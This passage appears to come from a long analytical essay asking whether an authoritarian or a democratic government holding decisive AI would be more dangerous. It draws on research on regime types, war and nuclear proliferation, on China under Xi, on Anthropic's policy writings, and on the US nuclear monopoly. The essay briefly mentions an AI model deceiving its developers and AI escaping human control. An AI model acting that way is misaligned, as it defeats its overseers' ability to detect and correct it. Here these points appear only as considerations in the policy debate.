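Suppose $L$ is 100, $C$ is 10, $d$ is 40 per cent and $s$ is 50 per cent. An attack then makes sense if the rival puts $m$ above 50 per cent. Domestic repression may raise $m$, because foreign leaders who have watched a government crush its own minorities may expect no better for themselves. If the chance of a successful attack is only 20 per cent, however, the left side cannot exceed 8, which is less than $C$, so the rival has no reason to attack however much it fears the leader.

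Several critics dispute that sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that a state could not count on sabotage to stop a rival and would have trouble saying exactly what would trigger an attack. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, stressed how hard it is to observe progress towards superintelligence from outside. A decisive improvement in an AI algorithm might happen on ordinary-looking computers, which would make it much harder to detect than a nuclear missile launch. A government could miss the real breakthrough, or bomb a harmless project because of faulty intelligence. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect information or precise red lines, and that states already deal with similar uncertainty about other weapons.

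Even a successful strike may only delay the project and drive it into secrecy. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded thirty years later that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret programme. AI data centres are easier to find than secret laboratories, but destroying them would not destroy the software or the knowledge of how to build it.

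These objections cast doubt on whether MAIM would prevent a race, but they do not make war unlikely. A rival could attack because it overestimated its chance of success or mistook a small lead for a decisive one. If both states had nuclear weapons, the retaliation could kill far more people than the repression that had frightened the attacker. The retaliation might also kill the repressed people themselves, since they live near the targets.

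## The argument that an authoritarian holder is more dangerous

Many people who take these dangers seriously think that a democracy had better get a decisive technology before a dictatorship does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Authoritarian governments repress their people more than democracies do, so they are more likely to turn a new weapon on them.
2. Fewer people inside an authoritarian state can stop the ruler.
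3. Some authoritarian regimes are also more likely to start wars and to seek the most powerful weapons.
4. Authoritarian governments take longer to correct disastrous mistakes.
5. So democracies should gain the advantage first.

The conclusion also assumes that the winning democracy stays a democracy, and that the attempt to win does not cause a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Supporters often leave out these assumptions.

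### Repression and the people who could stop it

Authoritarian governments repress more on average than democracies. In *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), the political scientist Christian Davenport tested this and examined which features of democracy reduce repression, using data on 137 countries from 1976 to 1996. Voters might restrain a government by threatening to remove it, or legislatures and other institutions might restrain it by blocking its decisions. Electoral participation and competition generally reduced torture and killing by the state. The other features he examined had no consistent effect.

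The protection often failed when a government faced violent conflict, especially civil war. Britain held competitive elections throughout the conflict in Northern Ireland but still interned almost 2,000 people there without trial between 1971 and 1975.

Partial democracy also seems to do little to limit repression. Davenport and David Armstrong found in 2004 that differences in the level of democracy had no visible effect on repression until a country was already quite democratic. Above that threshold, more democracy was associated with less repression. If the same pattern holds in reverse, a backsliding democracy could lose much of its protection against repression while still holding elections.

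Some of the statistical link between democracy and restraint comes from how researchers define the two. A government that bans opposition parties and jails their members scores badly on both democracy and repression for the same acts. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones showed in 2014 that democracy predicts some kinds of repression much better than others, and they attributed the difference to this overlap. They also found that features of a country's legal system predicted repression very well, which suggests that courts matter more than Davenport's results imply. The premise still holds after these corrections, but it describes averages among governments with ordinary weapons.

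Almost by definition, fewer people can stop an authoritarian ruler, so the useful question is how many still can. A party committee that can dismiss its leader constrains that leader, even though its members don't answer to voters. In another 2007 article, Davenport compared autocracies and found that single-party governments were generally less violent towards their people than other autocracies, though the results varied with the type of repression.

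### Which dictatorships start wars

Research on war points to the same division among autocracies. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that a leader's willingness to use force depends on whether anyone at home can punish him for a bad decision, and on what those people think of war. Officers tend to see force as a normal tool of policy, while civilian party officials are more sceptical because a failed war threatens their own positions. No such group can punish a personalist dictator, and the ruthlessness that brought him to power may also make him readier to fight.

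Weeks sorted autocracies by these two features and compared how often each kind started a militarised dispute with another state between 1946 and 1999. These disputes range from threats and shows of force to full wars.

| Type of regime | Can insiders remove the leader? | Background of the leadership | Example | How often it starts disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Yes | Civilian | Soviet Union under Khrushchev | About as often as democracies |
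| Junta | Yes | Military | Argentina, 1976–83 | More often |
| Boss | No | Civilian | Iraq under Saddam Hussein | More often |
| Strongman | No | Military | Uganda under Idi Amin | More often |

Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies, so simply comparing democracies with dictatorships would have hidden the main result. In her 2014 book *Dictators at War and Peace*, Weeks also found that personalist leaders were more likely to lose the wars they started and less likely to lose office as a result. That is worrying in a ruler who might hold a decisive weapon, because leaders usually learn caution from defeat only if they suffer for it.

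Other researchers agree that civilian party dictatorships are among the less warlike autocracies, but explain the pattern differently. In *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (2004), Peceny and Butler report that single-party regimes tend to be somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies, and personalist regimes more prone to conflict. In *Institutions of the Offensive* (2006), Lai and Slater argue that scholars have paid too much attention to whether one person makes the decisions, and that the institutions keeping the regime in power matter more. They think military governments start more disputes because they lack a strong party to control the country.

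This is only indirect evidence about world domination. Most militarised disputes kill few people or none, and a regime that rarely harasses its neighbours might behave differently if nobody could resist it. Insiders may also punish a reckless leader too late, which makes them a weak safeguard if one decision is enough to cause a catastrophe. Khrushchev secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, and his colleagues did not remove him until two years after the crisis.

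### Which dictatorships want the bomb

Until the 2010s, most statistical studies found that the type of regime made little difference to whether a state sought nuclear weapons. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) argued that these studies had missed an effect by grouping all autocracies together. Personalist dictators have a particular reason to want nuclear weapons, which deter foreign attack without strengthening generals who might overthrow the dictator. This is because a nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists, who cannot stage a coup. Such a ruler can also spend as much as he likes on the programme, as North Korea's did while many of its people were starving to death.

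Way and Weeks identified personalist regimes with an index built from eight questions, such as whether high office depended on the leader's favour and whether he controlled the security forces himself. By this measure Stalin and Mao were personalist dictators, while Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s, were not. Their data covered 1946 to 2009. Because historians disagree about when some nuclear programmes began, Way and Weeks repeated the analysis with two independent lists of dates.

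| Measure | First list of dates | Second list of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which personalist regimes pursued the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Same figure for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for a personalist regime, relative to others, after adjustments | About 5 times | About 6 times |
| Number of programmes started | 17 | 15 |

The adjusted odds account for a country's military resources, income and number of neighbours, and exclude economies too small to attempt a bomb. The number of neighbours stands in for how dangerous a country's surroundings are. Way and Weeks preferred it to a count of past conflicts because personalist rulers start more conflicts, so adjusting for past conflicts would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. The result still held when they tried several measures of conflict.

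A more serious problem is that bad management could produce the same figures. A regime that spends thirty years failing to build a bomb adds thirty years of pursuit to the total, while one that succeeds in five years adds only five. Way and Weeks therefore ran a separate analysis of when programmes started, ignoring how long they lasted. In one version, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as other regimes to start a programme in a given year. With so few starts, the estimate is imprecise. In some versions it was significant only at the 10 per cent level, but it was never weaker than that, which is respectable for so few cases. In their 2014 article, Way and Weeks kept the conclusion that personalist dictators are especially drawn to nuclear weapons.

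A rival explanation gives little weight to domestic politics. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that the only states that decide the bomb is essential to their security are very powerful ones and weak ones without a firm promise of protection from an ally. Many personalist dictatorships are in the second group, partly because few countries want to guarantee the survival of a dictator like Gaddafi. Both explanations could be partly right, but they imply different remedies.

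The data also leave out the case closest to a decisive technology. They begin in 1946 and exclude countries once they have the bomb, so the United States, the only state to have had a nuclear monopoly, never counts as a country that sought nuclear weapons. The United States was a democracy, and it built the bomb first because it was rich, had many scientists and was at war.

Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan, editors of *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), a book about newer nuclear powers, point out that personalist rulers want nuclear weapons more than other leaders do but are less able to develop them. A ruler who promotes cronies and keeps his officials isolated from one another will have trouble running a large technical project. According to the first list of dates, Libya pursued the bomb from 1970 to 2003. It never got one, although it had bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design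 from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

If the same holds for advanced AI, the dictators most eager to misuse it are unlikely to be the first to invent it. They might still steal or buy it, and copying software is much easier than setting up thousands of centrifuges. A capable state that falls under one person's control is more worrying. Stalin, for example, dominated a large and competent bureaucracy, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen American designs.

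### Mistakes that nobody dares to report

During Mao's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao, who dismissed him and started a campaign against anyone who agreed. The famine continued for about two more years. Most estimates of the death toll range from 15 million to over 40 million.

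The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a fairly free press, because newspapers report hunger and governments fear the next election. His claim is about famine and does not show that democracies correct every kind of error quickly. But his explanation relies on information that the government does not control and a penalty for ignoring it, and an authoritarian state usually lacks both.

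Modern China has more expertise to draw on than Mao had. Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Asked why nobody had stopped the excesses of China's zero-COVID policy, Shih said experts have many channels for advising senior leaders. In his view, bad policies persist because the Communist Party wants to preserve its power, not merely survive, so it will accept some deaths or a few years of slower growth rather than make scientists more independent or lose some control of the banks.

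China's zero-COVID policy did end abruptly in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities. An authoritarian government can reverse itself quickly once its leader decides to, and the protests seem to have been one reason China's leader did. Protests would put less pressure on a government with automated police, so this premise becomes stronger as the technology improves.

### The argument in the age of AI

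The best-known early version of this argument about AI is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He warned that a dictator with superintelligence could rely on robot soldiers and police that would never mutiny, and use AI to assess every citizen for signs of dissent. He wanted the United States and its allies to win the race to superintelligence by a comfortable margin, which would also give them time to make the technology safe. The series is now mainly of historical interest, but later writers have kept most of the argument's structure.

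One of them is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In January 2026 he published a long essay about the risks of AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and can run as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes four tools that such AI could give to a government bent on repression:

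- *Autonomous weapons*: millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army, then follow every citizen around at home.
- *Surveillance*: AI could break into computer systems, read everyone's communications and draw up a list of people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so openly.
- *Propaganda*: a personal AI agent that knew someone for years could shape most of that person's opinions.
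- *Strategy*: a "virtual Bismarck" could advise a leader on how to combine the other three.

Amodei then ranks the actors he fears. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already operates a high-tech surveillance state, including in Xinjiang. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards. Undemocratic countries other than China that host large data centres come third, because they might seize those centres. AI companies come last. Amodei admits that this is awkward for him to say, and notes that a company could use its products to brainwash its customers.

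The ranking is a judgment with clear reasons behind it, and it is less one-sided than many summaries of the essay suggest. Amodei wants democracies to have AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

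Amodei also answers the objection that other countries could defend themselves. He is not sure that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI, and there might never be a clear moment for a nuclear response to a takeover by surveillance and propaganda. He argues that countermeasures such as defensive drones would work only for a country with comparably good AI, and that rivals might never catch up with a leader whose AI builds better AI. But the practical obstacles to disarming a nuclear power remain.

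Like Caplan, Amodei warns that several lasting dictatorships could divide the world between them. His remedy is a democratic lead, which would not by itself protect anyone in China from such a dictatorship. To protect people there, the leading democracies would have to keep the technology from China indefinitely or have enough power to change how its government behaves. Amodei does hope that a democratic coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, which is a much more ambitious aim than self-defense.

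The same difficulty appears in *2028*, a policy paper that his company, Anthropic, released in May 2026. The paper also raises the concern that AI could replace the human enforcers of authoritarian rule, and it presents two futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chips, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, loopholes stay open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster.

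If AI capabilities double every six months, a lead of 12 to 24 months would make American systems 4 to 16 times as capable as Chinese ones by that measure, which might matter militarily. But in Anthropic's own favourable scenario, China gets AI similar to America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. If those models are good enough to automate repression, the lead delays the Chinese government's ability to do so by a year or two. Anthropic argues that the delay would give democracies time to set international norms and leverage to negotiate. The case for the lead therefore depends on what democracies would do with that time.

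The paper's claim that China is short of chips has solid support in the estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Its statement that Chinese exports have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent more effectively is less well supported. That statement goes further than the research of Beraja and colleagues, who could not show that the imports caused the decline in the buying countries' institutions.

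Both documents come from Anthropic, which has a great deal at stake. It supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies. It asks for laws against *distillation attacks*, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of someone else's, and names itself among the companies that have condemned them. It also wants to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips and promote American AI abroad. An argument can serve its author's interests and still be right, and Amodei also takes positions that could cost his company money. Fortune (2026) reported that he encouraged more laws like those of California and New York, which make AI developers disclose how they build and train their systems. Still, where the paper goes beyond describing a danger and recommends a policy that would help Anthropic, the recommendation needs independent evidence.

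### Party rule or personal rule in China?

If personalist dictatorships are the dangerous kind, the danger from China depends largely on whether it is one. After Mao died in 1976, the party developed rules about retirement and succession to prevent another ruler like him. Under Jiang and his successor, Hu Jintao, senior leaders shared power and could overrule each other. China was then close to what Weeks calls a machine.

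Xi Jinping has undone much of this. The legislature abolished the limit of two presidential terms in 2018, and in 2022 he began a third term as party leader. Shih told Patel that members of the Politburo, the party's council of about two dozen top officials, used to have some autonomy in their fields. Now Xi purges those who stall. He has also moved many decisions into committees he chairs, where almost everyone else is of lower rank and nobody dares to contradict him.

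The eight questions that Way and Weeks used give a rough way to judge how far power is concentrated in Xi. They include whether high office depends on the leader's favour, whether the top party body acts as a rubber stamp, and whether the leader has purged officers. Shih thinks that some officials rise because they depend on Xi, perhaps even because they are not very good, and that the top party body is mostly a rubber stamp. Xi has removed generals whom he had promoted, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer below him. On the other hand, no relative of Xi's is in line to succeed him, and the party still recruits and promotes millions of people through regular procedures.

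On balance, China has moved a long way towards personal rule while keeping a capable state. Nobody can be confident where it will end up, since Xi was born in 1953 and a successor might have to share power again. Forecasts of how China would use a decisive technology therefore need to consider the date, because the same party could present quite different risks in 2028 and 2040.

Because personal rule in China is recent, the country's past behaviour is also a limited guide to its future behaviour. China fought its last major war, the 1979 invasion of Vietnam, under a more collective leadership, so greater restraint on its leaders did not ensure peace. The years under Xi have so far brought clashes and threats but no large war.

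### Might the party stop dangerous AI sooner?

An authoritarian government could be safer in one respect, because rulers obsessed with keeping power have a strong motive to stop an AI system that might take it from them.

Shih's interview provides the best material for this argument. He summarised a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology, as saying that China should invest in AI but must not go all out before it knows where the brakes are. The party fears that someone outside China, or even inside the party, will use AI to undermine its authority. Shih expected it to place people in government agencies and companies to stop a system if necessary. He was almost certain that someone at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could already shut its system down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. He contrasted this with the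 United States, where in 2025 he saw nearly every company rushing towards AGI.

China has also put other aims ahead of speed at times. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Chinese authorities held back purchases to protect the domestic chip industry. That is equally consistent with a government willing to go slower and with one that expects a long contest and wants to win it without depending on American suppliers.

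When Patel asked what the people able to slow or stop AI development would watch for, Shih's example was AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Someone trained to spot forbidden content may not recognise a model that is deceiving its developers. Officials have also been enthusiastic about AI in practice. Big technology companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, and Xi met the company's founder.

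Authoritarian systems also tend to punish people who report problems. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. Before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the Soviet authorities kept quiet about what an accident at Leningrad had revealed about the same type of reactor, so the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it could be. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who saw something alarming would have to report it privately to officials and hope that they understood it and wanted to hear it. If they did, they could act faster than officials in most democracies because no court case or shareholders would delay them.

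The party's fear of losing power might prevent an accident, because it gives the party a reason to stop AI that it cannot control. But the same fear gives the party an equally strong reason to deploy AI that it can control, and so would encourage domestic misuse. Someone who thinks AI is likely to escape human control might therefore prefer a suspicious dictatorship to a careless democracy, while someone who expects AI to obey its owners should prefer the democracy.

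### From the premises to a race

Critics object most strongly to the step from "authoritarian governments are worse" to "democracies must get there first". Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei's essay, points out that "authoritarian" describes how a country governs itself, and says the threat it poses to others should be judged by whether it is aggressive. The article also accuses Amodei of ignoring the *security dilemma*, in which one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack, so the other state arms in response. It adds that a race would be very profitable for his company.

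The distinction between authoritarian and aggressive agrees with Weeks's findings, but it is less convincing as a complete reply. Automated repression would harm people in China even if it never extended abroad, and a state's past aggression reflects what its rivals could prevent at the time. The security dilemma is the stronger objection. A lead that Washington considers defensive could look to Beijing like preparation for the kind of domination that Amodei fears from China, and whether American dominance would be benign is a separate question.

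Anthropic replies that a close contest is the dangerous situation, because it pushes companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments hesitant to regulate them. It argues that a large lead would leave room for caution and make China more willing to negotiate. That could be true once the lead existed, but until then the leader has to move quickly to gain it, and the country behind has strong reasons to hurry, steal or sabotage.

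Democratic leadership can also be narrower than the phrase suggests. According to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026), the White House banned foreign use of Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, even by the company's own non-citizen employees. Such a ban shuts out people in allied democracies as well as in China unless Washington exempts them. The article presents the ban as evidence of a growing consensus that AI is a tool of great-power competition.

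Whether racing makes sense depends on quantities that the two sides seldom state. Let $q$ be the chance that a democracy gets the decisive technology first without a race, and $q'$ the chance if democracies race for it. Let $a$ be the chance that an authoritarian holder causes a catastrophe through misuse, $d$ the same chance for a democratic holder, and $r$ the extra risk of an equally bad catastrophe that racing creates through war or an accident. Racing reduces the total risk only if

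$$(q' - q)(a - d) > r.$$

Suppose that racing raises the chance of a democratic win from 70 to 85 per cent, and that the risk of catastrophic misuse is 30 per cent with an authoritarian holder and 10 per cent with a democratic one. The left side is then $0.15 \times 0.20$, or 3 percentage points. A race that added more than 3 points of risk would do more harm than good, even though an authoritarian holder would be three times as dangerous. If the democratic risk were 20 per cent, the threshold would fall to 1.5 points.

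## The argument that a democratic holder is also dangerous

The case for a democratic race depends heavily on $d$, the chance that a democratic holder would cause a catastrophe through misuse. The argument that this chance could be high has four premises. First, democratic governments show restraint largely because many people can refuse to take part in an abuse. Second, a few people could operate a decisive technology, so refusals would matter less. Third, a democratic government can become undemocratic. Fourth, owning such a weapon can change a government, for example by creating secrets that almost no elected official is allowed to know.

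The first premise is only partly right. Democracies win a disproportionate share of their wars, and von Knebel cites research that attributes this to caution in choosing them. Opponents of a war can speak openly, and leaders fear losing office if it goes badly. Neither restraint depends on soldiers disobeying, so a government with automated forces would still face both, at least until someone used those forces to close newspapers or cancel elections. Soldiers who can refuse orders are the last restraint, and they matter most when the others have failed.

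### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. This is the closest historical case of a democracy holding a decisive technology. In August 1945, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians. American voters and most members of Congress had not known that the weapon existed.

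Several prominent people wanted to exploit the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb programme, wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's nuclear programme before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner for disarmament, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviets out of eastern Germany and threaten to raze their cities if they stayed.

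President Truman did none of this. In 1946 his government proposed handing atomic energy to an international authority, but the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 he sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those planes could not carry atomic bombs, and the blockade lasted another ten months. When his navy secretary publicly called for a war to compel peace in August 1950, Truman rebuked him and said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

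Principle may have played a part, but the United States also had very few bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) published official figures for these years. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, and it is unclear why.

| Year | Official figure | Gartner's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

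By either count, the arsenal was tiny for most of the period. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, and says the armed forces had too few teams to assemble even the few bombs they had. In 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry atomic bombs. The Harmon report, a secret military review from May 1949, examined a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Red Army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

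The American public was also tired of war. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, and in early 1946 soldiers overseas demonstrated to be sent home. Officials felt little urgency, because American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953.

The monopoly never gave the United States a decisive military technology by the standard used here, because the Soviet Union had another way to deter an attack. American restraint in these years is therefore weak evidence about what a democracy would do if it could win easily and nobody could retaliate.

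The early 1950s are a somewhat better test. Mateusz points out that the United States did not strike Moscow then, when its rival was catching up, and counts this as significant evidence that it would not attack China to keep a lead in AI. The official American stockpile had reached 841 nuclear weapons by 1952, when the Soviet Union had perhaps fifty and little ability to reach American cities. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) that preventive war had far more support inside the government than people had assumed. In a private memorandum of 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether the country might have a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected the idea in 1954. Even then, an attack on the Soviet Union could have led to the destruction of Western Europe's cities, so the United States had reason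 to hold back out of both fear of retaliation and democratic principle, and it is hard to tell from the record how much each mattered.

The American nuclear monopoly is more informative about how a weapon changes its owner's government. In a 1949 speech excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and "a few others" knew. McMahon had been the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, and he now chaired the congressional committee that oversaw them. Even President Truman did not learn how small the arsenal was until 1947, when a witness said his face turned grim and grey. Congress could hardly judge a strategy of atomic war without knowing how many bombs the country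 had.

### How one person came to command the bomb

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint, mainly on generals, some of whom would have used the weapons. The July 1945 order to bomb Japan let the air force drop further bombs as they became ready. On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman halted atomic bombing unless he expressly approved it. A 1946 law put the weapons in the custody of a civilian commission rather than the army. In 1948 a policy paper, NSC-30, left the decision to use them to the president.

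For a time the weapons spread faster than this control. In the late 1950s Eisenhower secretly authorised certain commanders to fire nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from Washington. Kennedy's government then began fitting weapons with coded locks, so that the troops holding them could not fire without permission from above. The arsenal was already very large, and it peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

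Today the US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement. He may consult advisers but does not have to. He proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order to the crews, who check that it is authentic but do not judge whether it is wise. Land-based missiles could leave their silos within minutes.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, said that officers could refuse an illegal order, but when senators asked what would happen after a refusal, he said he did not know.

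In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl objected that Americans had replaced democratic control of nuclear weapons with *guardianship*, Plato's idea that people with special knowledge should rule. Nuclear strategy requires technical knowledge, but also moral judgments, such as whether to threaten the lives of millions of civilians. Dahl denied that specialists were any better at these judgments than other citizens.

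In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the American constitution, which requires Congress to declare war and, on her reading of the right to bear arms, spreads military power across the population. She also argues that earlier wars depended on soldiers continuing to consent to fight, whereas a missile force needs so few people that one leader can kill millions without the population's cooperation. Her reading of the constitution is contested, but her argument about soldiers' consent does not depend on it.

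Defenders reply that deterrence requires speed. A missile from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine can arrive sooner, which might leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Congress could not meet in that time, and an enemy who thought the United States could not respond in time might be more tempted to strike.

The need for speed is a good argument for letting one person answer an attack that has already begun, but a much weaker one for letting one person start a nuclear war, when there would usually be time to consult others. Submarines that can survive an attack weaken the case for haste even in retaliation, since the country could still strike back the next day. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the secretary of defense and the attorney general should have to certify any order to use nuclear weapons first. Supporters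 of the present system worry that such a rule would make American promises to defend allies less believable.

American democracy survived all this, which counts against the claim that a powerful weapon soon destroys a democratic government. But nuclear weapons are of little use for controlling a population, so voters could tolerate one person controlling the arsenal while courts and elections worked as before. If the same officials had put a drone army under one person's command, also for the sake of speed, they would have given that person the means to rule the country by force.

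### Bombing people who had no vote

Britain captured Iraq from the Ottoman Empire during the First World War and governed it under a League of Nations mandate. Suppressing a revolt in 1920 took tens of thousands of British and Indian troops, and British taxpayers resented the cost. Churchill, then colonial secretary, wanted the Royal Air Force to replace most of the garrison, and in October 1922 it took over military command of the country. Officials called the policy *air control*. If a tribe rebelled or refused to pay taxes, aircraft could drop warnings and then bomb its villages and livestock.

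Arthur Harris commanded a squadron in Iraq and later led the bombing of German cities. He reported in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a large village within 45 minutes, killing or injuring a third of its people. Air attacks on clans that had defied the government killed 144 people around Samawah in the winter of 1923–24, by one count.

These were acts of an elected government. Since 1918 nearly all adult men in Britain and most women over 30 had been able to vote. Iraqis could not vote in British elections, and the king whom Britain had installed in Baghdad depended on British aircraft. Democratic pressure encouraged the policy, because British voters wanted fewer soldiers abroad and lower taxes, and bombing offered both. The first Labour government, which took office in January 1924, kept air control even though some of its members had denounced it.

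Lionel Charlton, the air force's chief staff officer in Iraq, saw bombing victims in a hospital, objected to the policy and asked to leave his post. His superiors sent him home and the bombing continued. A few squadrons were doing work that had once taken an army, so there were too few people involved for a mass refusal to be possible.

This case has limits. The aircraft of the 1920s were not decisive between great powers, although the villagers could not defend themselves against them. Historians such as Priya Satia also stress how much secrecy and racial ideas about Arabs reduced criticism in London. Still, Britain did not have to become less democratic to use air control. Elections protect the people who vote in them, and perhaps others they care about. A holder with colonies, occupied territory or large numbers of stateless residents could be a model democracy at home and still commit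 domestic misuse.

### When a democracy stops being one

Other democracies have also lost protections at home. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks several thousand experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions and combines their answers into indices. Its *Democracy Report 2026* estimated that the level of democracy for the average person in the world had fallen by 2025 to its 1978 level. It also estimated that 74 per cent of people lived in autocracies and that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic.

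The report found that the United States' score on the liberal democracy index fell by 24 per cent in one year, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st. For the first time in more than fifty years, V-Dem did not class it as a liberal democracy. It remained an electoral democracy, a country with genuine elections but weaker civil liberties and weaker checks by courts and the legislature. Congress's ability to check the president fell especially far, while the ratings for elections held steady. By the definition used here, the United States was still a democratic holder, but with weaker checks than before.

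Andrew Little and Anne Meng have questioned whether ratings like these measure what they are meant to. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they looked at indicators that need less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits and how many journalists are in jail. These showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade. One explanation is that experts had become more pessimistic, perhaps because of heavy news coverage of democratic decline. Fariss found the same kind of problem in human rights ratings.

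V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen answered in the same journal that modern leaders often weaken democracy in ways that simple counts miss. For example, a ruling party that has captured the courts and television stations may still sometimes lose an election. The researchers also found no convincing evidence that their experts had grown more pessimistic over time.

Both sides have a point about the world as a whole, where the size of the decline depends on what is measured and whether large countries count for more than small ones. The dispute settles little about the United States after 2024, because Little and Meng's data end earlier. Experts may have personal reasons to judge an American president harshly, especially if they work at universities in conflict with him, so the exact figure of 24 per cent deserves little trust. Weaker congressional control is easier to confirm from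 the public record. The argument does not depend on a long decline, only on the possibility that an established democracy could lose much of its protection within a few years.

Democracies that start to slide toward dictatorship can recover, though estimates of how often vary. Von Knebel cites a 2021 study by Boese and colleagues in which only about a fifth of democracies that started to slide avoided a breakdown. Using a different count, Marina Nord and colleagues at V-Dem found in 2025 that about half of all slides since 1900 later reversed, including some that had already ended in dictatorship. Those recoveries needed people who could protest, vote or desert the ruler, and a democracy that broke down while it held a decisive technology might not have the same chance to recover.

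The danger also accumulates. If a democracy has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down in any year, the chance that it will do so at least once in fifty years is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39 per cent. If the annual chance is 0.2 per cent, the fifty-year chance is about 10 per cent. The longer a holder keeps its lead, therefore, the more stable its government must be to keep the total risk low.

### Surveillance systems in free and unfree countries

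A democracy can build tools that would suit an autocrat even without breaking down. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (June 2026) compared six AI systems from countries with different kinds of government. They used leaks, audits, contracts and news investigations to trace each system through ten stages, from the original idea to later oversight. They expected the features that help authoritarian practices to differ greatly between regimes.

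| System | Place | Finding | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras | United States | Police gave vague reasons for searches, which made audits ineffective | Expanding |
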